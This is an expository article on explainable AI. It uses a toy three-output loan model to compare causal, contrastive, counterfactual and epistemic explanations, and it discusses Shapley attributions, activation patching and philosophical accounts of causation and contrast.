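# Causal, contrastive, counterfactual and epistemic explanations of machine-learning outputs

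## The four kinds of explanation and the questions they answer

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A model here is a function that takes the features of one case, such as a person's income and debt, and returns a score for each possible output. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces this function by searching a large family of functions for one that makes few errors on recorded examples. The search does not favour functions that a person can follow. Freiesleben (2023), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, traces the opacity of neural networks and similar models to this procedure, since even someone with all the information about a model may find it very hard to see why one case came out as it did.

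An explanation answers a question about a machine-learning output. Causal explanations address what caused the output, contrastive explanations why it was not some other output, counterfactual explanations what would have changed it, and epistemic explanations how far to believe it. This grouping is convenient but not an official standard, and researchers use the labels inconsistently. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) notes that researchers often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, although the terms are not synonyms.

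### A loan model with three outputs

A small invented model is enough to show all four kinds at work. It has learned from a lender's past decisions, and it predicts whether a loan officer would refuse an application, refer it or approve it. It uses three features: income (I) and debt (D), both in tens of thousands of dollars, and years in the job (T). The scores are:

- refuse = D + 1
- refer = D + T − 1
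- approve = I + T − 3

For example, an applicant who earns $30,000, owes $20,000 and has spent one year in the job has I = 3, D = 2 and T = 1. The refuse score is 2 + 1 = 3, the refer score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the approve score is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. The model returns the output with the highest score, which is "refuse".

A score of 3 has no unit and is hard to read alone. Many models therefore pass their scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

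P(refuse) = e³ / (e³ + e² + e¹) = 20.086 / 30.193 = 66.5%

The same division gives 7.389 / 30.193 = 24.5% for "refer" and 2.718 / 30.193 = 9.0% for "approve". The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. An output that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.7 times as probable.

### Four answers about one refusal

| Kind | Question | Answer for this applicant |
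|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made the model return "refuse"? | A debt of $20,000 brought the refuse score to 3, and the applicant's income and time in the job were too low to lift either of the other scores that far. |
| Contrastive | Why "refuse" rather than "refer"? | After only one year in the job, the applicant has a refer score one point short of the refuse score. |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the output? | With an income of $60,000 instead of $30,000, the output would have been "approve". |
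| Epistemic | How far should anyone believe the output? | "Refuse" has a probability of 66.5%, so about one such output in three will be wrong, provided that the model's percentages match how often it is right (its calibration). |

The counterfactual answer is correct because at an income of 6 the approve score rises to 6 + 1 − 3 = 4, while the refuse score stays at 3. All four answers are true of the same output, but they do not pick out the same features. The model is fully transparent, yet an applicant who had the three formulas would still have to decide which of the four questions to ask, so the differences between the kinds of explanation do not come from opacity alone.

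### What the explanation is about

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. Someone who asks "Why refuse?" may want either of two things explained. One is the event of the model returning "refuse", which nobody doubts happened. The other is the claim that the output expresses, that a loan officer would refuse this applicant. This claim may be false, and a person who asks about it wants reasons to accept it.

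Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), distinguished two kinds of question. Someone who asks an explanation-seeking why-question assumes that a statement p is true and wants to know why it is the case. Hempel called the other kind "reason-seeking or epistemic", because the person asking leaves the truth of p open and wants grounds for believing it. If a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and a listener replies "Why should this be so?", the listener wants evidence, since the hurricane has not veered yet. Hempel thought "Why is it the case that p?" was a misleading way to put such a question and preferred to ask what reasons there are for believing that p.

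Hempel also connected the two. In the simplest form of his account, an explanation is an argument in which general laws and particular facts together entail the explanandum, and so show that it was to be expected. An adequate explanation of p is therefore also a reason to believe p. The loan model fits this account rather well. If the three formulas serve as the laws and the applicant's figures as the facts, "the model returned 'refuse'" follows by arithmetic. But this argument supports only the statement that the model returned "refuse", which was never in doubt. To support a conclusion about the loan officer, it needs the further premise that the model's outputs usually match what officers do, and the evidence for that premise has to come from outside the formulas.

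A good reason to believe that something happened can also fail to explain why it happened. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, gave the example of a newspaper account of an accident. A reader can infer many details of the accident from the account, but the account is not itself the explanation, even if it reports the explanation. Similarly, the loan model's record of past successes is a good ground for believing today's output, but it does not show what produced that output. Salmon also doubted that explanations are arguments at all, partly because we can infer earlier events from later ones but cannot explain earlier events by later ones. We can distinguish explaining an event from justifying a claim about it without settling that question.

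Even when everyone agrees that the event is the explanandum, "the effect of income" is ambiguous, because it may mean an effect inside the model or in the part of the world that the model represents. Freiesleben combines this distinction with another, between association (two things vary together) and causation (an intervention that sets one to a chosen value from outside changes the other), which gives four possible explananda. In his example, a model predicts a high risk of stroke for a patient with a body-mass index of 33. The model would have predicted low risk had the index been 27, but this does not establish that losing the weight would make the patient less likely to have a stroke.

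Changing the income entered from 3 to 6 changes the loan model's output, but a lender may care about whether a real pay rise would sway a loan officer, or whether the applicant would repay. The effect on an officer depends on whether officers weigh income as the model does, and the model may have learned its weight for income from something that merely accompanies income in the records. Repayment is a separate question, because the model was trained on officers' decisions, not repayments.

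In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) base a broad attack on the field partly on this point. They write that XAI by default explains "the model, not the world". In one of their cases, a model predicts loan default, and an attribution method, which gives each feature a number for its contribution, ranks age as important. Age may not even be correlated with default, so the problem goes beyond mistaking correlation for causation. The model may use age to subtract age-related variation from other features that do predict default, which would make age what statisticians call a suppressor variable. The attribution would then be right about the model but useless for learning about borrowers.

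A defender of XAI can reply that its methods were only meant to describe models. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that view but ask why developers then offer the methods to doctors and other professionals as a reason to trust a system. This is a fair complaint about how people present and read explanations, but it has much less force against an explanation that states plainly what it explains.

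### Where the lists of questions came from

Researchers were sorting explanations by question before present-day machine learning. Second-generation expert systems already answered what, why and how questions (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020, *Explanation Ontology*). One list that XAI researchers still borrow comes from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who in 2009 studied context-aware applications, software that senses a user's situation and acts on it unprompted. They showed crowdworkers scenarios involving these applications, collected the questions people wanted to ask, and coded them into types. According to Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, some questions concerned inputs and outputs, others concerned the system's reasoning (why, why not, how, what if and what else), and the rest concerned certainty and control.

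In *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (2011), Lim and Dey then built the questions into a prototype that used location, movement, sound and other signals to infer whether a phone's owner was available. Users picked a question from a menu. If they asked why the program had not classified a sound as talking, they saw a bar chart of the evidence for and against. With "how to", they asked when the program would infer a different value. The prototype showed certainty as a percentage for sound and motion, and as an error in distance for location.

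*Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) looks back on this work and restates the types for machine learning. Early experiments had found why and why-not explanations the most effective for understanding and trust. Later ones found that people reached the same goal in different ways. To learn how a phone application would behave in a new situation, a user could ask the what-if question, or could act the situation out and then read the why explanation. The paper connects why-not with contrastive explanation and how-to with counterfactual explanation, and it describes certainty as help in deciding how much to trust an output. If why explanations are counted as causal, these types are close to the list of four.

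Liao and colleagues split the how-to question in two. "How to be that" is about which changes, usually the smallest, would produce a different output, and "how to still be this" is about which changes would leave the output as it is. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), a form for recording what explanations a system offers, still uses both. Liao and colleagues also matched questions to algorithms and found no one-to-one fit, so the name of an algorithm is a poor guide to which question its result answers. An example that differs slightly from the current case and receives a different output can help answer why, why not and how to be that. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni et al., 2018) likewise reports that developers commonly use feature importance for both why and why-not explanations.

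*Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) lists nine types of explanation, drawn from the literature with health care in mind: case-based, contextual, contrastive, counterfactual, everyday, scientific, simulation-based, statistical and trace-based. Causal and epistemic explanations have no entries of their own, apparently because many of the nine types differ in the material they present, and several kinds of material can include causes or grounds for belief. A trace-based explanation, for example, is causal in the ordinary sense because it lists the steps by which a system reached its recommendation. A statistical explanation might give the percentage of similar patients who recovered after a treatment, which a doctor could take as a ground for accepting the recommendation.

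The nine types also cover needs that the four kinds leave out. In the design study behind *Explanation Ontology*, Chari and colleagues held a panel with three diabetes specialists and then walked clinicians through a prototype. More than half the time, the clinicians needed everyday explanations, which appeal to general knowledge and experience, or contextual ones, which draw on the patient's wider situation. The panel was small, but neither type clearly fits any of the four kinds.

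*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger sample from a neighbouring field, with 1,893 questions from 100 people who were shown videos and written reports of robots doing housework. Why-questions made up 9.8% of these, and 28% of the why-questions named an explicit contrast, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" When participants rated the importance of their own questions, why-questions had the second-lowest average, while questions about how a robot would handle possible difficulties and make sure that it acted correctly ranked highest. Those questions are closer to the counterfactual and epistemic kinds than to the causal kind. The proportions are unlikely to carry over to a loan model, though, because the largest category (21.4%) was questions about the details of what the robot had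 done, and a model that returns a single decision has few such details to ask about.

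## Causal explanations: what made the model give this output

The causal answer about the refused applicant listed a debt of $20,000, a low income and a short time in the job. The model received all these inputs together, so listing them does not show which of them made it return "refuse". To distinguish causes from inputs that were merely present, many researchers use a test from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's structural causal models, in which X is a cause of Y if changing X from outside would change Y.

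### Causal models and interventions

*Position* (Karimi, 2026) defines a structural causal model as having four parts. Exogenous variables stand for everything taken as given. Endogenous variables get their values inside the model. Each endogenous variable has a structural equation, which computes its value from the variables that directly influence it. A probability distribution describes how common each setting of the exogenous variables is. In the loan example, the circumstances behind an application form are exogenous. Income, debt, years in the job, the three scores and the output are endogenous, and the formulas for the scores are structural equations.

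These equations are assignments, so "Refuse = D + 1" means that the debt determines the refuse score. Rearranging it into D = refuse − 1 is valid algebra but changes the causal claim, as Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The new claim, that the score determines the debt, is false here because overwriting the score does not change the debt.

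An intervention removes one structural equation, puts a constant in its place and leaves the others alone. Pearl writes this with the do-operator. For the refused applicant, do(D = 1) sets the debt to $10,000 instead of $20,000. The refuse score falls from 3 to 2 and the refer score from 2 to 1, while the approve score stays at 1:

P(refuse) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e¹) = 7.389 / 12.826 = 57.6%

The probability was 66.5% before, so this change in debt has an effect of about 9 percentage points. The output is still "refuse".

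Setting a variable can give a different result from observing it. Suppose that all the applicants in the lender's records have one year in the job, and that half earn $30,000 and owe $20,000, while the other half earn $60,000 and owe nothing. Among applicants observed to have no debt, the average probability of "refuse" is 4.7%, because they all have the higher income. If the lender instead enters zero debt on every form, the average is 23.4%, because half the applicants still earn $30,000. The first figure is P(refuse | D = 0), and the second is P(refuse | do(D = 0)), which is the only one of the two that isolates the effect of debt.

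### When a fact counts as an actual cause

An effect of 9 points does not show whether the debt caused this refusal. Lawyers often ask whether the outcome would have occurred but for the alleged cause. Income passes this but-for test because an income of $60,000 would have changed the output to "approve". Time in the job also passes, because three years would have raised the refer score to 4 and changed the output to "refer". Debt fails the test, at least if ties go to "refuse", because reducing the debt lowers the refuse and refer scores together, and even with no debt the refuse and approve scores only tie at 1.

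However, the but-for test gives wrong answers in some simple cases. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle a moment later.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 to handle such cases and revised it in 2005. Halpern's version of 2015 is simpler than either. It counts X = x as an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

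- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2:** There is another value of X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that giving X the other value while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 is obvious, and AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2 is the main test. In the bottle case, W contains the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. Billy's throw is not a cause because there are no actual facts that, when held fixed, make the bottle's survival depend on whether he throws.

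The original definition, which *Causes and Explanations* restates in an appendix, also allowed W to take values that it did not actually have, and so counted too many events as causes. Suppose that a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires a gun alone. A loads, B does not shoot, and C does. The original definition made A's loading a cause of the death, because it let us consider a situation in which B shot and C did not. Allowing only actual values rules this out, but it also means that when two events would each have been enough for the outcome, each is only part of a cause.

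Under Halpern's definition, the applicant's debt is a cause of the refusal, even though no change to the debt alone would have averted it. If we hold the refer score at its actual value of 2 and set the debt to zero, the refuse and approve scores are both 1, so the output is "refer".

This verdict depends on including the scores in the causal model. If the causal model contained only the three features and the output, there would be no refer score to hold fixed, and the debt would not be a cause. Halpern regards this kind of dependence as an advantage, because including a variable shows that one cares about the mechanism. He also concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful. The explanation "debt caused the refusal" is therefore incomplete unless it states which variables the causal model contains.

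### How much each feature contributed

All three features are now causes of the refusal, but the definition does not rank them. Attribution methods rank features by giving each one a number. One of the most popular methods uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

To compute Shapley values, one reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves when each feature appears. The size of the movement depends on which features came before it, so one repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. If v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, the attribution for feature i among M features is

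φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all M! orders and S is the set of features that come before i. The attributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

The formula does not specify how to compute v(S), and a model cannot run with some of its features missing. One way to fill in the missing values is conditioning, which averages over past applicants who share the known values. The other is intervention, which sets the known features and draws the rest from all applicants, whether or not they share the known values.

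The two kinds of applicant in the lender's records show the difference. The refuse score is D + 1, which does not use income. It is 3 for applicants who owe $20,000 and 1 for those who owe nothing, and it averages 2. (This case adapts an example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.)

| Known about this applicant | Expected refuse score, conditioning | Expected refuse score, intervention |
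|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Income only | 3 | 2 |
| Debt only | 3 | 3 |
| Income and debt | 3 | 3 |

With conditioning, an income of $30,000 implies a debt of $20,000. Income therefore changes the expected score by 1 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, so income and debt each get an attribution of 0.5. With intervention, income gets 0, because the score's formula does not contain it, and debt gets 1.

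Janzing and colleagues conclude that intervention is right, because an algorithm's inputs cause its output, and asking what an input contributed means asking what happens when someone changes it. SHAP's creators had defined the attributions in their widely used software package by conditioning, and used intervention only as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was correct, and that researchers who tried to bring it closer to the official definition were making it worse.

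Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. For a refused borrower they favour intervention, which they tested on a model that predicted default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking used interventional Shapley values. This result was close to guaranteed, because the model was linear on the scale they measured, and in a linear model the interventional attribution equals the change that resetting a feature produces.

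Their case for conditioning comes from cancer research. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a type of model that tends to keep only some of the genes in a correlated group. Conditioning spread credit across each group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would reasonably prefer that ranking, but it is evidence about the disease rather than about what made the model give its output.

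Chen and colleagues also found that conditioning gave credit to body-mass index in a mortality model that did not use it as an input. They suggest using this to detect models that rely on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates. That seems a good use, as long as nobody treats the credit as a measure of the excluded feature's effect inside the model.

Intervention also has a drawback, because it runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. In the table, setting the income to $30,000 while drawing the debt from all applicants includes people with that income and no debt, whom the lender has never seen. For this reason, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditioning in risk management. The loan formulas behave sensibly for any combination, but a neural network might not, since training never corrected its errors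 on combinations that don't occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both methods, as conditioning requires a further model of how the features are related. Intervention is still the better choice for explaining what made the model give an output. Even a strange result for an unrealistic applicant is true of the network, but conditioning can credit a feature the model doesn't use, which is false as a causal claim about the model.

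### Causes outside the model

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's true features from the figures entered into the algorithm. They can therefore set the inputs freely without knowing anything about the applicant's life. They would need a causal model of the world only if they wanted to intervene on the true features.

Suppose the applicant lost a previous job a year ago and borrowed $5,000 to get by. Without the job loss, the applicant would have had three years in the job, a debt of $15,000 and the same income. The scores would have been 2.5 for "refuse", 3.5 for "refer" and 3 for "approve", so the output would have been "refer". The job loss was therefore a cause of the refusal, although it is not a feature of the model. Nobody could learn this from the three formulas alone, because they do not describe how losing a job affects debt.

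The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* calls methods "internally causal" if they measure the effect of input features on the output, and "externally causal" if they measure the effect of real-world concepts. Externally causal methods can give a loan applicant causes in familiar terms, but any error in the model of the world carries over into the explanation. Karimi proves that the true causal model would be enough to answer the main questions in explainable AI. The proof assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables, which a lender who has only application forms can hardly check. Recourse, the action a person can take to get a different decision, also depends on the causal structure of the world.

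### Copying internal states between runs

One can also intervene between the inputs and the output. A neural network computes its output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations, and researchers can overwrite them during a run. The standard technique is activation patching:

1. Run the network on a first input and record the output.
2. Run it on a second input and save the activations.
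3. Run it on the first input again, but replace the activations at one chosen place with those saved from the second run, and let the rest of the computation proceed normally.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the first run.

In the notation of structural causal models, the third step is do(state = the value it takes for the second input). A large change in the output indicates that the chosen place affects it.

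The result of patching depends on which second input supplies the copied value. The scores in the loan model are internal states, so a researcher can patch the refused applicant's refer score, which is 2. An applicant with a debt of $20,000 and three years in the job has a refer score of 4, and copying that score changes the output to "refer". An applicant with a debt of $10,000 and two years in the job has a refer score of 2, so copying it changes nothing. A researcher who tried only the score of 2 might conclude that the refer score has no effect on the output.

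*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one shows what restores a behaviour, while copying them the other way shows what breaks it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the output measure could lead to different conclusions about the same network.

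Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the selected neurons had caused the answers. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin, and the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons apparently supply something the model needs for all these questions, and there was no sign that they carry information about any particular capital, such as Paris.

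### Whether a network has only one causal account

Researchers often describe a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Phrases such as "the circuit for this task" suggest there is only one.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying 12 neurons from the first step ("which country?") made the model rank "France" above "Paris". The answer switched in this way for 10 of 11 questions in each of two models and 8 of 10 in a third. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to switch the answer, and two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so for 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 switched questions in the respective models. Copying neurons from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin by about 85 to 92%, so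 part of the effect was general disruption.

Halpern's definition allows an outcome to have several causes, so separate subsets of neurons that each change the answer can all be causes of it. If a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match, each is a cause, and removing either prevents the fire. It is therefore correct to say that a given subset caused the answer, but not to call that subset "the neurons responsible", which implies that no other subset did.

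Incompatible accounts of how a network works are more troubling. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logical steps. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to locate one or the other in the network. None of the many other networks they tested had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but not to one.

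These networks are far simpler than language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and reached a milder conclusion. The task was always to copy a word from earlier in the text, but the words ranged from rare to common. The circuits differed in structure, yet connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Structural differences were thus poor evidence of different mechanisms. The tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two separate rules. But because the tests compared whole components, they could have missed differences inside them.

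To show that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm is therefore informative only if the mapping is restricted. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the same circuit has different interpretations at different levels of detail, so having more than one interpretation is unavoidable.

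Karimi calls the study of networks' internal mechanisms a prime example of successful, exact causal discovery. This is fair for individual neurons, since every equation is known. But people cannot follow billions of equations, as Karimi also notes, and when researchers group neurons into a few understandable variables, several accounts can fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several accounts may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or allows people to control it. That is enough for many engineering purposes, but not for someone who wants to know which steps the network actually took.

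### Whether a trained model has causes at all

Intervening on a model seems to presuppose that one part of it can cause another. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) denies that it can, for two reasons. First, a trained model approximates a mathematical function, and people who ask for an explanation want to understand that function. Second, the model is software, which several recent philosophical accounts treat as an abstract specification, distinct from any computer that runs it. Buijsman accepts that causal processes occur on the chip, but argues that they belong to one implementation and that the function itself doesn't cause its values, just as 2 + 2 doesn't cause 4.

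Buijsman proposes explaining outputs through counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different had the input been different. This keeps most of the philosopher James Woodward's account of interventions. Woodward requires an intervention on X to cause X, override everything else that influences X, affect the outcome only through X, and be independent of the outcome's other causes. Buijsman finds that a change to a model's input meets all four conditions once the word "cause" is removed from them.

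An interventionist can reply that a running computation is a physical process that people routinely manipulate. In activation patching, for example, researchers overwrite stored numbers mid-run and observe what follows. Janzing and colleagues likewise write of causation in a technical system of inputs and outputs.

The two views differ in how they account for the direction of explanation. A debt can explain a refusal, but not the reverse. Mathematical dependence does not guarantee this asymmetry, because with enough detail fixed one can calculate in both directions. Buijsman mentions programs that take a desired output and find the nearest input that yields it. He answers that any implementation must execute earlier steps before later ones, so changing a value late in the run does not affect earlier values. This is correct, but it relies on the causal order of the implementation, as he acknowledges.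 The interventionist has the considerable advantage of getting the direction straight from the structural equations.

Malfunctions are a harder test for both. Buijsman points out that an implementation gives the same answers as the abstract model only if it has no bugs or faults, and infers that the two are different things. Suppose a memory fault changes the applicant's refuse score from 3 to 0 and the computer prints "refer". The formulas still give "refuse", so the function cannot explain the result the applicant received, while a causal account can cite the fault. But nobody would count the fault as part of how the loan model works, so the interventionist has to admit that people sometimes mean the function when they talk about the model.

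Even without a fault, the abstract model and the running model can differ slightly. Yavuz used a low-precision number format in the two-step experiment and repeated some measurements with the same neurons but a different arrangement of the computation. The results differed by up to 0.5 on the model's score scale, while the smallest margins in the experiment were about 1. Buijsman could include the number format and the order of operations in the function, but it would then be closer to a description of a particular machine running.

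The dispute makes little practical difference, since both sides would set the debt to $10,000 and find a probability of 57.6%. It mainly concerns what the explanation is about. If we ask why this applicant received "refuse" on this occasion, we are asking about an event, and events have causes. Buijsman's account fits better when we ask why the model gives "refuse" to anyone with these three figures, because that question is about a function.

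## Contrastive explanations: why this output rather than that one

Under Halpern's definition, income, debt and time in the job all caused the refusal. An applicant who expected approval and one who expected a referral would therefore get the same list of causes, although they probably want to know different things. A contrastive explanation compares the fact (the output that occurred) with a foil (a named alternative that did not occur, here the output the applicant expected) and cites only what made the difference between them.

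### From contrast classes to the Difference Condition

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, discussed the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was to hand the apple back to Eve, but not if the alternatives were the other fruits in the garden. Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the contrast class. Speakers seldom list the alternatives because context usually makes them obvious.

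Changing the contrast class can leave a question with no answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a brain disease that develops in only some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, his untreated syphilis explains the difference. But if everyone at the son's country club has also had untreated syphilis, it cannot explain why he has paresis and the other members do not.

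Van Fraassen required an answer to favour the fact over the rest of the contrast class, but found it difficult to say what "favour" means. Bengt Hansson had proposed that a good answer makes the fact more probable than the average member of the class. However, people who take vitamin C for a cold nearly always recover, so this test would count vitamin C as the explanation of their recovery even if it has no effect on colds.

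David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that would not also have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. He also liked going to places where he had good friends, but that would equally have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

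Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a counterexample to Lewis's test. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it caused his trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he chose Monash rather than Oxford.

Lipton's rule is the Difference Condition, which Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) quote in full in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...". The event corresponding to the Monash invitation is an invitation from Oxford, so the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford sent none. Unlike Lewis's test, which considers an imagined history in which Q happens, Lipton's considers what was missing from the actual one.

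Lipton admitted that the condition was too simple. It does not define "corresponding", and it applies easily only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature did not rise. Similarly, a single loan application has only one output. But a classifier makes the comparison easier because it also computes a score for the foil, and we can look at what contributed to each score.

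### Whether "rather than" means more than "and not"

Dennis Temple objected in 1988 that contrastive questions are nothing special. He argued that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so if P and Q cannot both happen, it is enough to explain P and point out that P ruled out Q.

Lipton replied that the fact often does not rule out the foil. We can explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis by saying that only Smith had syphilis, although Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. Even when the fact does rule out the foil, the choice of foil matters. A sprinter's steroid use can explain why he won rather than a rival who took none, but not why he won rather than a rival who also took them. Temple's reading cannot account for this difference, because it implies that whatever explains P explains it against every alternative.

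Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. His preference for modern plays explained why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* one evening, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it did not explain why he went out. This seems the best of his arguments, since anything that explains "P and not Q" should also explain P.

Someone who wants to do without a separate category of contrastive explanation can still follow Christopher Hitchcock, who proposed in 1999 that we explain P on the assumption that either P or Q is true. The loan model has an exact counterpart. Assuming that the output is either "refuse" or "refer", the probability of "refuse" is

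e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.086 / 27.475 = 73.1%

This figure depends only on the gap between the two scores. Hitchcock's proposal reduces contrastive questions to ordinary ones, but applying it still requires knowing the foil.

### One refusal, two foils

Subtracting the foil's score from the score of the fact removes everything that contributed equally to both:

- refuse − refer = (D + 1) − (D + T − 1) = 2 − T
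- refuse − approve = (D + 1) − (I + T − 3) = D − I − T + 4

For the refused applicant, with an income of 3, a debt of 2 and one year in the job, the gaps are 1 and 2. The features affect them as follows:

| One more unit of | Change in the gap to "refer" | Change in the gap to "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Income (I) | 0 | −1 |
| Debt (D) | 0 | +1 |
| Years in the job (T) | −1 | −1 |

Only time in the job explains why the output is "refuse" rather than "refer", because debt raises both scores equally and income is in neither formula. All three features help explain why the output is "refuse" rather than "approve", even though the applicant, model and output are the same in both cases.

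An attribution for the refuse score alone would assign all of it to debt, which is correct but doesn't tell someone who expected a referral why the output was a refusal instead. A feature can therefore cause an output without explaining a particular contrast.

### Comparing an output with another case

In 2021, the computer scientist Tim Miller extended structural causal models to two kinds of contrastive question. The first, "Why P rather than Q?", contrasts a case's actual output with one it did not get. The second, "Why P here but Q there?", contrasts two actual cases that got different outputs.

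In Miller's example, a program classifies a picture as a crow. The animal's beak, feathers and wings are good evidence that it is a bird, but they cannot explain why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", since magpies have them too. A better answer is that the bird lacks a magpie's white plumage. If someone instead asks why one picture is a crow but another is a magpie, the answer can point to white feathers visible in the magpie's picture. For both questions, Miller defines an answer as a pair of different values of the same variable, one that helped cause the fact and one that goes with the foil. The foil's value is hypothetical in the first question and actual in the second.

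Suppose that another applicant to the loan model has the same debt and the same time in the job but earns $60,000, and the model therefore outputs "approve". Income alone explains why the model refused the first applicant but approved the second, because they differ in nothing else. Lipton regarded this as one of the main uses of comparing actual cases. The comparison holds fixed everything they share, including similarities that the person asking does not know about.

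But the explanation also depends on which applicant is used for comparison. An applicant who earns $30,000, has no debt and has spent three years in the job also gets "approve", with a score of 3 against 1 for "refuse" and 2 for "refer". Compared with that applicant, the refused one has too much debt and too little time in the job, and income is irrelevant. A lender could therefore direct attention towards or away from income by choosing whom to compare the applicant with.

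### A logical definition

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define answers to both forms of question in formal logic. For two cases S and S′, an answer consists of a statement θ about S, a contrasting statement θ′ about S′, and a context χ that is true of both. It must satisfy

- S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ P ∧ ¬Q
- S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬P ∧ Q

where ⊨ means "guarantees", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, θ and the context are true of S and guarantee P without Q, while θ′ and the context are true of S′ and guarantee Q without P. Among the answers that qualify, the definition selects the shortest, and breaks ties in favour of the one with the most in the context.

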